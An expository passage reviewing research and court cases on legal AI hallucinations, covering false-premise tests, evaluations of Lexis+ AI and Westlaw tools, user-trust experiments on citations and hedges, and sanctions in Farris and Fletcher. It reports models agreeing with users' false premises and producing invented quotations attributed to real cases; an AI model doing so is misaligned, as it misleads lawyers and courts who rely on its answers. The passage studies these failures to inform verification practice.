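People who are still learning about a legal issue may ask questions that contain a mistake. Dahl and colleagues tested how models respond to such questions by asking for a judge's dissent in cases where that judge had not dissented, and for the year in which the Supreme Court overruled decisions it had never overruled. GPT-4 accepted the false dissent in 69 per cent of Supreme Court cases and 84 per cent of appeals cases, and gave a year for 53 per cent of the decisions that had never been overruled. PaLM 2 accepted nearly every false premise. Llama 2 accepted almost none, but often because it responded that the case or the judge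 did not exist. Schwartz's request for "specific holdings in federal cases" contained the same kind of false premise.

The researchers also measured calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. To estimate confidence, they sampled ten more answers to a question and took the share that agreed with the model's main answer. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6 percentage points for PaLM 2, 10 for GPT-3.5, 19 for GPT-4 and 42 for Llama 2, and all four models were overconfident. GPT-4 was the most accurate of the four but was less well calibrated than PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5.

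When asked who wrote a Supreme Court opinion, GPT-4 was right about 20 per cent of the time. Its confidence was 44 points too high, so it must have repeated its answer in roughly 64 per cent of the samples. Models tended to name the same few justices, such as Justice Story in Llama 2's case. Asking again exposed the guesses about Kalai's birthday, but it works less well when a model gives the same familiar name every time.

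This kind of confidence is a statistic about the model. Dahl and colleagues did not test how sure the answers sounded or how much readers believed them.

### Tools that search a legal database

Legal publishers presented retrieval as the remedy for hallucinations. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its tool Lexis+ AI. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters later bought, wrote in 2023 that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content.

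Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these claims with 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly beforehand so that they could not pick only those the tools answered badly. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice, 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts about a case, and 22 contained a false premise. One of the false-premise questions asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels. The researchers ran the questions between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. A second person graded a sample of 48 and agreed with the first on 85 per cent of them.

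The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. Suppose someone asks whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. "Yes", with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the decision that recognised the right, is accurate. "Yes", with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a decision about police questioning, is a hallucination, although the answer is correct and the case is real. A refusal, or a "yes" with no citation, is incomplete.

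| Tool (spring 2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4, which the researchers tested without a database, hallucinated more often than any of the three tools, so retrieval seems to have helped. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both had a rate of 17 per cent, but Ask Practical Law AI could search only practice guides and articles by the company's own lawyers, and it often gave no usable answer. Excluding incomplete answers, the error rate is about 21 per cent for Lexis+ AI, 44 per cent for Westlaw's tool and 46 per cent for Ask Practical Law AI. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, at 350 words on average, so they had more chances to contain an error.

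### What the publishers objected to

The first version of the study, in May 2024, tested only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. It also quoted an executive's claim that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero", but LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) pointed out that he had been talking about Westlaw's tool. According to LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024), the researchers replied that Thomson Reuters had refused their repeated requests for access to that tool. The company then gave them access, and Westlaw's tool did worse than Ask Practical Law AI.

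Thomson Reuters next objected to the questions. It reported an accuracy of about 90 per cent in its own tests, in which two lawyers graded each answer, and said that the study included types of question that its customers rarely or never asked. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) had already explained in the preprint of *Hallucination-Free?* that they made the questions hard on purpose, because lawyers need research most on hard questions. They did not claim to estimate the error rate in everyday use, and only the publishers know what customers ask.

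Both figures could be right for the questions each test used. But unusual questions alone do not explain the study's result, since the tools also made many errors on the general research questions. Outsiders can't check the 90 per cent figure without seeing the company's questions and grades.

LexisNexis used a narrower definition of hallucination. Its chief product officer told Legal Dive that the company's own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, the company wrote that it promised "not perfection" but that all linked citations were free of hallucinations. A link shows that a document exists, but Magesh and colleagues replied that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would also keep that promise.

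The researchers' definition is more useful to a lawyer, who needs a source that supports the argument. The position paper *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) goes further and argues that a legal claim is reliable only if its source has authority in the right place and at the right date. But because the researchers' definition is wide, the 17 to 33 per cent is not the share of answers with an invented case. Most of the errors Magesh and colleagues describe involve real sources.

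### How retrieval can still fail

A research tool first has to find the right document, but many search systems look for text that resembles the question, and similar wording can belong to a different legal subject. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. When they asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure ruling by another judge, probably because the plaintiff's name was Luther and the short text used the word "judge" nine times.

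A model can retrieve the right document and still misread it. A court opinion describes both sides' arguments and the lower court's ruling before reaching its own conclusion, and a model can mistake any of these for the holding. Westlaw's tool cited *Doo v. Packwood* for the view that a ban on running a grocery store in a building might be unenforceable, but that was the trial court's view, which the decision in *Doo* reversed. In another answer, the tool attributed to a court something the opinion had only reported about the defendant, the company behind the game *Second Life*.

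The document may also be out of date. Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, although the Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. It cited a case that was still good law but discussed the older decision that had applied the test. LexisNexis' signal for the cited case was positive, so a lawyer who checked only that signal would have seen no warning.

Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the answer first, then added citations and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, this safeguard made the error harder to trace, because it removed the citation but left the false statement in place.

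Finally, the tool can cite a case that does not support its claim. Lexis+ AI defined the "equity clean-up" doctrine, which lets a court decide related issues together, but cited a case that discusses only the "clean hands" doctrine, which bars people who have acted unfairly. It also presented a Missouri law against sleeping on state land as valid and cited *Byrd v. State*, the decision in which the state's highest court struck the law down.

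The researchers compared the answers with the documents each tool listed and estimated how often each cause contributed to a hallucination. A hallucination could have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor search results | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source from the wrong place, court or date | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error in reading or reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
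| Agreeing with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

These are estimates, because the researchers could not see which passages the models had received. They suggest that better search would have helped Lexis+ AI most, while Westlaw's tool more often had useful documents but misread them. The tools did well on questions with false premises, partly because saying they had found no relevant source counted as a correct answer.

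### Newer models and tools

Retrieval systems with newer models still make unsupported claims. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) analysed eight laboratory systems that combined two search methods with four models. The questions concerned the European Union's data protection law and a French-language national civil code. Depending on the system, between 8 and 48 per cent of answers contained at least one claim that the reference text contradicted or did not support.

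GPT-5's results depended heavily on the search method. With a search that matches words, 20 per cent of its answers to data protection questions and 8 per cent of its answers to civil code questions contained an unsupported claim. With a search that matches meaning, the figures were 36 and 22 per cent. The rate also depends heavily on whether answers or individual claims are counted. In the word-matching system, only 1.5 per cent of GPT-5's individual claims about data protection were unsupported, but an average answer contained 18 claims, so about one answer in five had at least one unsupported claim.

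Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested what models do when the right authority is missing, which was Schwartz's situation. Each of 5,314 items showed a passage from a court opinion with the description of a cited case removed, and the model had to choose the right description from a list. In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the right description with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the correct answer. Six chatbot-style models still picked a description in these items, at rates from 38 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 86 per cent for the older GPT-4o-mini.

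Jev, a more cautious model that gives a probability for each option and writes no text, picked a wrong description in 30 per cent of these items. It also rejected the right description in 26 per cent of the items that had one, while the chatbot-style models did so in under 8 per cent. An unnecessary "none of these" means an extra search for a lawyer, so the added caution may be worthwhile. Demir's chatbot-style models were mostly small and ran with little reasoning, so the best models of late 2026 may do better. However, Demir cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which false citations did not steadily decline, and GPT-5.1 produced more of them than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

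Software can also check citations after a brief is written. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from briefs and asked five models to find them. GPT-5 caught 84 per cent of the errors, taking an average of 15 steps per excerpt. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 55 per cent. If both figures come from the same count, about six in ten of its alarms were false. All five models had trouble with subtle errors, so reading the case is still necessary even when a checker finds no problems.

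These three studies do not give a current error rate for Westlaw or Lexis, because none tested the publishers' research tools. In June 2026, UNC Law Library still gave the error rate for legal retrieval systems as 17 to 33 per cent, but that range comes from a study of three products as they worked in spring 2024. LexisNexis had released a second version of its tool before that study's first update, and Thomson Reuters launched CoCounsel Legal in August 2025. The newer studies do show that retrieval, better models and automatic checks all leave some errors for a person to find.

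### United States v. Farris

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky and three other states, examined a brief containing such errors by a lawyer who had used Westlaw's own AI platform, CoCounsel. John Farris had pleaded guilty and was appealing against the longer sentence he received for a leading role in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had practised for 40 years without discipline. Howe had a staff member upload trial court documents to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft. He then worked on the draft for six hours and prepared the reply brief the same way.

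The judges first became suspicious because the brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources, although all three sources were real. They also found no similar wording in any other relevant authority, which made a simple mix-up unlikely.

Howe's brief also misstated two of the court's own decisions. It said the court had reversed a longer sentence in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. It quoted the court in *United States v. Anthony* as finding no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, when the defendant had conceded being a supervisor. The court did set aside a sentencing increase in *Anthony*, but over how to count the participants in the crime.

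Howe admitted that the false quotations came from the AI tool and that he had not checked the draft properly. The opinion does not establish how CoCounsel produced them, so it is unclear whether its search failed or the model misread what it found. Howe could have caught the errors only by reading the sources, as with any false attribution.

The judges held that citing real authorities did not excuse him, and they cited Magesh and colleagues to warn that tools from trusted legal publishers can also be inaccurate. They listed six "relevant steps" for lawyers who use AI:

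1. Review and validate what the tool produces.
2. Consider whether to tell clients about it or obtain their informed consent.
3. Protect confidential information and the privilege between lawyer and client.
4. Adopt a policy on AI for the whole firm.
5. Bill ethically for work done with AI.
6. Keep up with the rules of each jurisdiction.

Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, says lawyers should take these steps, but the judges wrote only that the relevant steps "may include" them. Only the first concerns verification, but elsewhere in the opinion the judges required lawyers to check the accuracy of every citation they submit, whatever tool they use. They also faulted Howe for leaving staff to supervise the AI's work.

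The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. It appointed a new lawyer to write new briefs, which delayed a decision on Farris's sentence.

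## Why readers believe an answer that names its sources

Since 2023, several teams have tested how adding or removing sources, explanations and expressions of doubt affects people's trust in a chatbot's answer. None of the experiments below used invented court decisions. Most gave quiz, exam or medical questions to paid online participants, so the results apply to lawyers and researchers only by analogy.

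### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well readers can judge a model's answer without seeing the probability the model assigns to it. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o trivia questions.

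The researchers sorted the estimates into groups by confidence and calculated a calibration error:

error = Σ (n₉ / N) · |confidence₉ − accuracy₉|

Here n₉ is the number of answers in a group, N is the total number of answers, and the other two terms are the group's average confidence and its share of correct answers. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 29 percentage points, mainly because readers were too confident. Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations had a much larger calibration error than the models' own probabilities did.

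Steyvers and colleagues also measured discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' probabilities were higher for the right one about 75 to 78 per cent of the time. Readers' estimates were higher for the right one only 59 or 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with the nine-word version.

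Self-assessed knowledge of a subject did not seem to help. Participants who expected to get more than half the questions on a topic right were no better at estimating the model's accuracy. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and they chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions.

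The size of the overconfidence depends partly on the choice of questions. The researchers wanted examples from every level of model confidence, so they included many questions the models were unsure about, and the models were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time. Someone who expects a chatbot to be right 80 per cent of the time may be correct in everyday use and still count as overconfident here. This objection doesn't apply to discrimination, which measures whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, whatever its average level.

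### Citations that few people look at

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether a citation raises trust even when it has nothing to do with the answer. In March 2024 they had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a bracketed number that showed a web address when the reader moved the mouse over it. Some participants got addresses that a Google search had returned for the answer, while others got random addresses from earlier participants' questions.

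Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. A single bracketed citation produced most of the increase, and the difference between one and five was not statistically significant.

The figures from Ding and colleagues only weakly support their conclusion that even random citations raised trust. After allowing for age, education and other characteristics, having citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but making them random lowered it by 0.27. That leaves random citations about 0.13 points above no citations, which is not much more than the standard error of either estimate (0.09). When readers had checked the random citations, average trust was 7.55, slightly lower than for answers without citations, although this difference could easily be due to chance.

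Readers moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or 9.8 per cent. This makes the lower trust in random citations puzzling, because readers who never saw the addresses could not have known they were irrelevant. Part of the difference may be due to chance. Each person gave about ten ratings, but the analysis treated all 3,040 ratings as if they came from different people, which makes every difference in the experiment look more certain than it is.

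People trusted answers less when they checked the citations. Ding and colleagues interpret this using the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trust is the opposite of monitoring. A customer who trusts a mechanic, for example, does not watch the repair. On this view, people check because they already doubt the answer. But participants rated each answer only once, so the experiment cannot rule out that looking at a citation's address caused the doubt. Checking a random citation did not lower people's trust in the chatbot's next answers.

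The researchers counted it as "checking" whenever the mouse passed over a number, which can happen by accident, and more easily with five numbers than with one. They did not record whether the answers were right. Participants chose their own questions and may have known some of the answers, so higher trust in this experiment was not necessarily misplaced.

### Explanations, links and contradictions

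To find out whether trust is misplaced, researchers need answers they know to be wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people accepted it in nine. Their average confidence in those nine cases was 6.15 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly higher than the 5.97 when they accepted a right answer.

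The researchers then ran a larger experiment with 308 people in the United States. Each answered eight factual questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional system called Theta also answered each question, and participants did not know that it was wrong half the time. Theta's answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both. The last column of the table shows how sure people were of their own final answers.

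| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Confidence when it was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 4.9 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 5.5 |
| Links | 73% | 68% | 5.4 |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% | 5.6 |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. But a chatbot that cites sources usually explains its answer too. When answers came with both explanations and links, people accepted 77 per cent of the wrong ones, almost the same share as when answers came with neither, and they were more confident.

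The links led to real, relevant pages that mostly contained accurate information, so this is a best case for sources, since an invented citation gives the reader nothing to find. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link still gave the right answer only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had links and did not open them. Participants chose whether to open the links, so opening them may not account for the whole difference.

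Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People agreed with these three answers 70 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for wrong answers with a consistent explanation. Contradictions seem to help readers reject wrong answers, though with only three examples the difference may be partly due to the particular questions. They are also easy to miss, since readers usually accepted these answers even though the explanations were under 180 words long. The invented text of *Varghese*, which also contradicted itself, was far longer.

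### Searching less when an answer is at hand

Theta's users could open its links but were told not to search the web themselves. In an earlier experiment with the same first author, Sunnie Kim, people could use any source they liked. For *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions in September 2023. One group had no AI. The others saw answers that the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and presented as coming from a fictional search engine. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

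Without the AI, people searched the internet for an estimated 93 per cent of the questions. With it, they searched for 19 per cent, were less accurate (64 per cent compared with 74), and took longer (2.1 minutes per question instead of 1.6). The researchers had chosen the questions partly because the AI got half of them wrong, which is an unusually high error rate, so the loss of accuracy would be smaller with a better system. The drop in searching matters more here, because people who would otherwise have looked for themselves mostly stopped once they had a finished answer with links.

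People also report more checking than they do. Participants opened a link for about a third of the AI answers they saw, but for about two thirds they reported that their final answer was based partly on their own reading of the linked sources. Some of this overreporting may be honest misunderstanding. One participant wrote that a link whose title matched the AI's answer was enough to assume the answer was right. A reader like that has seen evidence that a source exists, or seems to, without learning what is in it.

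Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Almost 95 per cent said they verified answers at least sometimes but not always, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did. The most common method was to look for more information online. These figures are self-reported, and if the users overstated their checking as much as the participants in the medical experiment did, the true rate of checking is a good deal lower.

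### What users reply in recorded conversations

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied how people respond to chatbots outside the laboratory. They analysed 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, from about 98,000 conversations. Some of the conversations came from ShareChat, which collects those that users posted publicly, and the rest from WildChat, whose users had agreed to share theirs. In 368,644 pairs, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation.

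Of these answers, 31.9 per cent invoked an outside authority, such as research, reports or experts, but only 1.33 per cent contained a web address. An answer might therefore mention "the agency's official notice" without giving the user a link to it.

Both percentages need correction. The software that detected authority language was right in only 67 per cent of a small sample of the cases it flagged, which would bring 31.9 per cent down to about 21. It may also have missed some cases, and no one measured how many. The saved conversations also omit sources that users probably saw on the screen. Only 0.5 per cent of the recorded answers from Perplexity, a search service that normally displays its sources, contain a web address, but Kim and her co-authors got five to ten sources with each answer when they used it in 2024. Even with these corrections, the text of the answers mentioned authorities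 many times more often than it gave a web address.

Users questioned or disputed 28.7 per cent of the answers. Biswas and Lin used a language model to sort the replies into checking (asking for a source or for confirmation, as in "Are you sure?"), challenging (disputing the answer or offering a correction) and accepting (carrying on without doing either). One person reviewed 200 replies labelled as checking and 200 labelled as challenging, and agreed with 89 and 92 per cent of the labels respectively. Nobody measured how many checking and challenging replies the model had missed.

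Users did not necessarily believe the other 71 per cent of answers. The records contain their messages, but not the links they opened or the searches they ran in another window. Someone who finds a decision in a legal database and then asks the next question counts as accepting the answer, just like someone who never looked. A user who finds that the decision does not exist and closes the chat leaves no reply, so that answer is missing from the data. The 28.7 per cent figure does not measure verification either. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, he was checking in Biswas and Lin's sense but got no independent evidence.

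People checked and challenged answers somewhat more when the answers invoked an authority or included a web address. This seems to conflict with the finding that citations raise trust, but these features were not assigned at random. People may receive more references when they ask about disputed matters, where they would question the answer anyway.

Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the top tenth of those with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned or disputed at least 70 per cent of the answers. Theta's users showed a similar split, as most never opened a link while a minority always did. Frequent questioning was also more common in technical help (14 per cent of conversations) than in writing tasks (5 per cent). This may be because a faulty command fails as soon as the user runs it, while a false citation looks fine until somebody tries to find the source.

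### Which explanations have evidence behind them

The best-supported explanation is that fluent, detailed wording makes an answer more believable. In experiments, adding an explanation made people more likely to accept a wrong answer, and lengthening one made them more confident without improving their judgement. Confident phrasing also matters, as Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They tested dozens of phrases in a simulated trivia task in which people could rely on an answer or look it up. Participants relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4 per cent of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52 per cent and "I am certain it's" 96 per cent. The published percentages go up in steps of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, but the differences are very large. None of these experiments tested whether the numbers in a legal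 citation increase belief on their own, for example by comparing "a 2019 appeals decision" with "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)".

Citations may also persuade because, before chatbots, a reference with a volume and page usually meant that somebody had found the source. Some users still read references this way. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people, one of whom said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". Another took a label of high confidence to mean that the system had already double-checked its answer. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, bracketed numbers raised trust although readers hardly ever looked at the addresses behind them. These findings fit the explanation, but nobody has tested whether the effect comes from past experience with references or simply from an answer that looks more complete.

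There is much less evidence about people who mistake a chatbot for a search engine. Schwartz gave this mistake as his reason, and the drop in internet searches from 93 to 19 per cent shows that people use an AI's answer in place of a search. However, the fictional system in that experiment was presented as a search engine, with links, so its users were not confused about what it was. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to show everyone the same answer and tell only half of them that the system had searched for it.

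Readers overestimated the models when Steyvers and colleagues chose unusually difficult questions, perhaps because a good record on easy questions had led them to expect the same accuracy on hard ones. But they could not have formed that expectation during the main experiments, because they did not learn which answers were right as they went along. Experience outside the laboratory is mixed. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 81 per cent of users had noticed a false or inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days, though for 27 per cent this happened only rarely. They still rated AI answers as moderately believable, at 3.4 out of 5. People may notice errors on subjects they know and go on trusting the chatbot about the rest, but no one measured this.

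Checking sources takes time, which discourages some people from doing it. With Theta, people who opened a link spent 2.1 minutes on a question, compared with 1.1 for those who did not. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed admitted to skipping sources when in a rush. A legal citation can take much longer to check than a quiz answer, especially for someone without a subscription to a full database who has to read the whole decision.

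### Do people doubt the answer and still not check?

If checking takes a lot of effort, people might accept invented citations without believing in them very much, which would be overreliance without overtrust. This explanation depends on a distinction that Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) make in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of experiments in this field, between being sceptical of an answer, verifying it, and relying on it. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few measured scepticism directly.

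A simple calculation shows when it makes sense not to check. Let p be the probability that a citation is real, c the cost of checking it and L the loss from using a false one. Checking is worthwhile if

(1 − p) · L > c

Suppose a reader is 95 per cent sure of a citation and would need ten minutes to check it. Checking is worthwhile only if a false citation would cause more than 200 minutes of trouble. For a casual question it usually would not, so the reader can reasonably skip the check. A lawyer sanctioned for a false citation faces far more trouble than that. The risk also grows with the number of citations. In a brief with twenty such citations, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent, if the errors are independent.

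The account fits some of the evidence. When Theta gave a wrong answer without explanation or links, people agreed with it 78 per cent of the time, but their average confidence was only 4.9 on a scale whose midpoint is 4. Several said they had to go by intuition because they had nothing to check. Blanchard and colleagues also describe an experiment by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, who planted false information in a model's answers and recorded how 77 people worked with them. One typical behaviour among those who relied too much on the model was to hesitate over a false statement and then accept it.

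Other results are hard to explain by the effort of checking. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, readers could see where a citation led by moving the mouse over a number, which takes about a second. They did this for fewer than one answer in ten, and their trust was higher when they had not looked. If readers had doubted the answers and only the effort had put them off, they should have made such a quick check more often. But an address alone does not prove much, and participants lost nothing if an answer was wrong. In the medical experiment, people with an AI answer took longer to finish than people who had no AI and searched for themselves, so saving time cannot be the whole reason those with an AI answer searched so little.

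The confidence ratings also suggest that people really believed the answers. Including an explanation and links with Theta's wrong answers raised people's confidence from 4.9 to 5.6. In the think-aloud study, people's confidence in the wrong answers they accepted averaged 6.15 out of 7. They were not certain, but people who privately doubted an answer would be unlikely to give it such a high rating.

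Overtrust therefore seems common when an answer looks well supported. Doubt without checking is more likely when the answer looks bare or when something has already gone wrong, as it had for Schwartz once his opponents reported that they could not find his cases. The two can also work together, because the more a person trusts an answer, the less checking it seems worth the effort. To separate them, researchers would need to record how sure people are of each citation, then let them verify it with varying amounts of effort. None of these experiments did both.

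### Warnings, confidence labels and expressions of doubt

A remedy can reduce acceptance of wrong answers by making people distrust all answers. It improves judgement only if trust falls more for wrong answers than for right ones. Links to real pages met this condition in the Theta experiment, lowering agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points and raising agreement with right ones by 6 when there was no explanation.

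General warnings have been less effective. A review by Blanchard and colleagues describes a randomised trial in which Kıyak and colleagues had medical students use ChatGPT to make diagnoses. The standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not significantly change how often the students took its advice. In another experiment in the review, Spearing and colleagues warned people about AI as a source of information. The warning lowered their general trust in AI, but false statements from an AI influenced their reasoning as much as before. None of these experiments tested a notice about the training cutoff, which is a narrower kind of warning.

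Bo and colleagues, also in that review, tested three remedies with 400 people solving logic problems and estimating quantities from pictures. The remedies were a permanent disclaimer, highlighting on the words with the highest model uncertainty, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they mostly failed to help people separate good advice from bad. Some participants became more confident after a poor decision.

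Warren and colleagues tested "factuality indicators", signs next to an answer meant to help users judge it. Each of 5,151 American adults saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 milligrams instead of 100. Some screenshots had a label of high or low confidence, a percentage (85 or 30), or icons for sources, and others had no indicator.

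Before learning which answers were right, people rated the right ones 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and the wrong ones 3.63. Signs of confidence made almost exactly the same difference, with answers averaging 3.77 when shown with high confidence and 3.62 with low confidence. The effect was about as large for right answers as for wrong ones, so low-confidence signs lowered ratings of both without making people better at spotting errors. Such signs can help only if the system shows them mainly on wrong answers, and in this experiment the researchers showed high and low confidence with right and wrong answers alike.

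Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. This is a minor weakness, since the indicators are meant to help before people know the truth. A more serious problem is that people disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Interviewees took it to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely it followed its source. Another drawback is that people's trust fell further when an answer marked as high-confidence turned out to be wrong.

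Hedges in the answer itself had a larger effect in the medical experiment. In one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but it seems…"), and in another, half began with an impersonal one ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). The first-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI from 81 to 75 per cent and raised accuracy from 64 to 73 per cent, close to the 74 per cent accuracy of people who had no AI. The impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. People who saw the first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system in future, which gives a company a reason not to add them.

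The hedges in that experiment appeared at random, so people could not use them to tell which answers were wrong. Accuracy in the first-person group was also nearly the same whether or not an answer had a hedge. The hedges probably made people warier of the system as a whole, which helps when half of its answers are wrong. With a system that is right 95 per cent of the time, the same wariness might lead people to reject more good answers than bad ones.

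Steyvers and colleagues showed readers answers worded with low, medium or high confidence, then picked out the cases in which the wording matched the model's own probability. In these cases, readers' estimates were closer to the truth and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so informative hedges improved their judgement rather than just lowering their trust. However, the result comes from cases selected after the fact, not from a chatbot that adjusted its wording as it answered.

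More targeted advice may also help. Cabrera and colleagues, whose work Blanchard and colleagues also review, told users where an AI system tends to fail, and this made them better at finding its errors in three kinds of task. For legal research, the equivalent would be a note that volume and page numbers are often wrong and that a real case may not contain the quoted words. Nobody in these studies tried this with citations.

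Better judgement did not lead to better answers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, because participants who recognised a doubtful answer had no way to find the right one. A reader who doubts a citation is in a better position, because a database search can usually show whether the source exists, but the reader still has to do the search. In the medical experiment, where participants could search the internet, a first-person hedge raised the share of questions for which they did so from 23 to 34 per cent.

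## Fletcher v. Experian: invented quotations after three years of warnings

American lawyers have had far more warning about invented citations than the people in these experiments. News stories, training courses, professional guidance and hundreds of court decisions about the same mistake followed *Mata v. Avianca*, the first prominent case. Even so, on 18 February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief with 16 invented quotations, nearly all credited to real decisions. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) went through the quotations and the lawyer's explanations one by one.

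### Sixteen quotations and five misstatements

Robert Fletcher claimed that someone had stolen his identity and opened a car finance account in his name. His lawyer, Shawn Jaffer, sued the lender, Bridgecrest, and the credit reporting agency Experian. The trial judge found that Jaffer had not done even a minimal investigation before suing, and ordered him and his firm to pay about $33,000 towards the two companies' legal fees. Jaffer appealed, and Heather Hersh, a lawyer at his firm, signed the reply brief. The brief, which argued about when judges may penalise lawyers, contained the invented quotations.

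Hersh's brief credited 15 of the 16 quotations to nine real court decisions and the other to Bridgecrest's brief. Four supposedly came from *Fox v. Vice*, 563 U.S. 826 (2011), a Supreme Court decision on the legal fees a defendant can recover when only some of the claims against it were frivolous. One reads, "The court must determine which fees were incurred because of the frivolous claim." This is a fair summary of the rule in *Fox*, but the Supreme Court did not write that sentence.

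Anyone who looks up a fake case will fail to find it, as Avianca's lawyers did with *Varghese*. But the citation for the sentence attributed to *Fox* leads to a real decision on the right subject. A judge who knows the case will recognise the rule and have little reason to look further. To find the error, someone has to search the decision for those exact words, then do the same for every other quotation in the brief.

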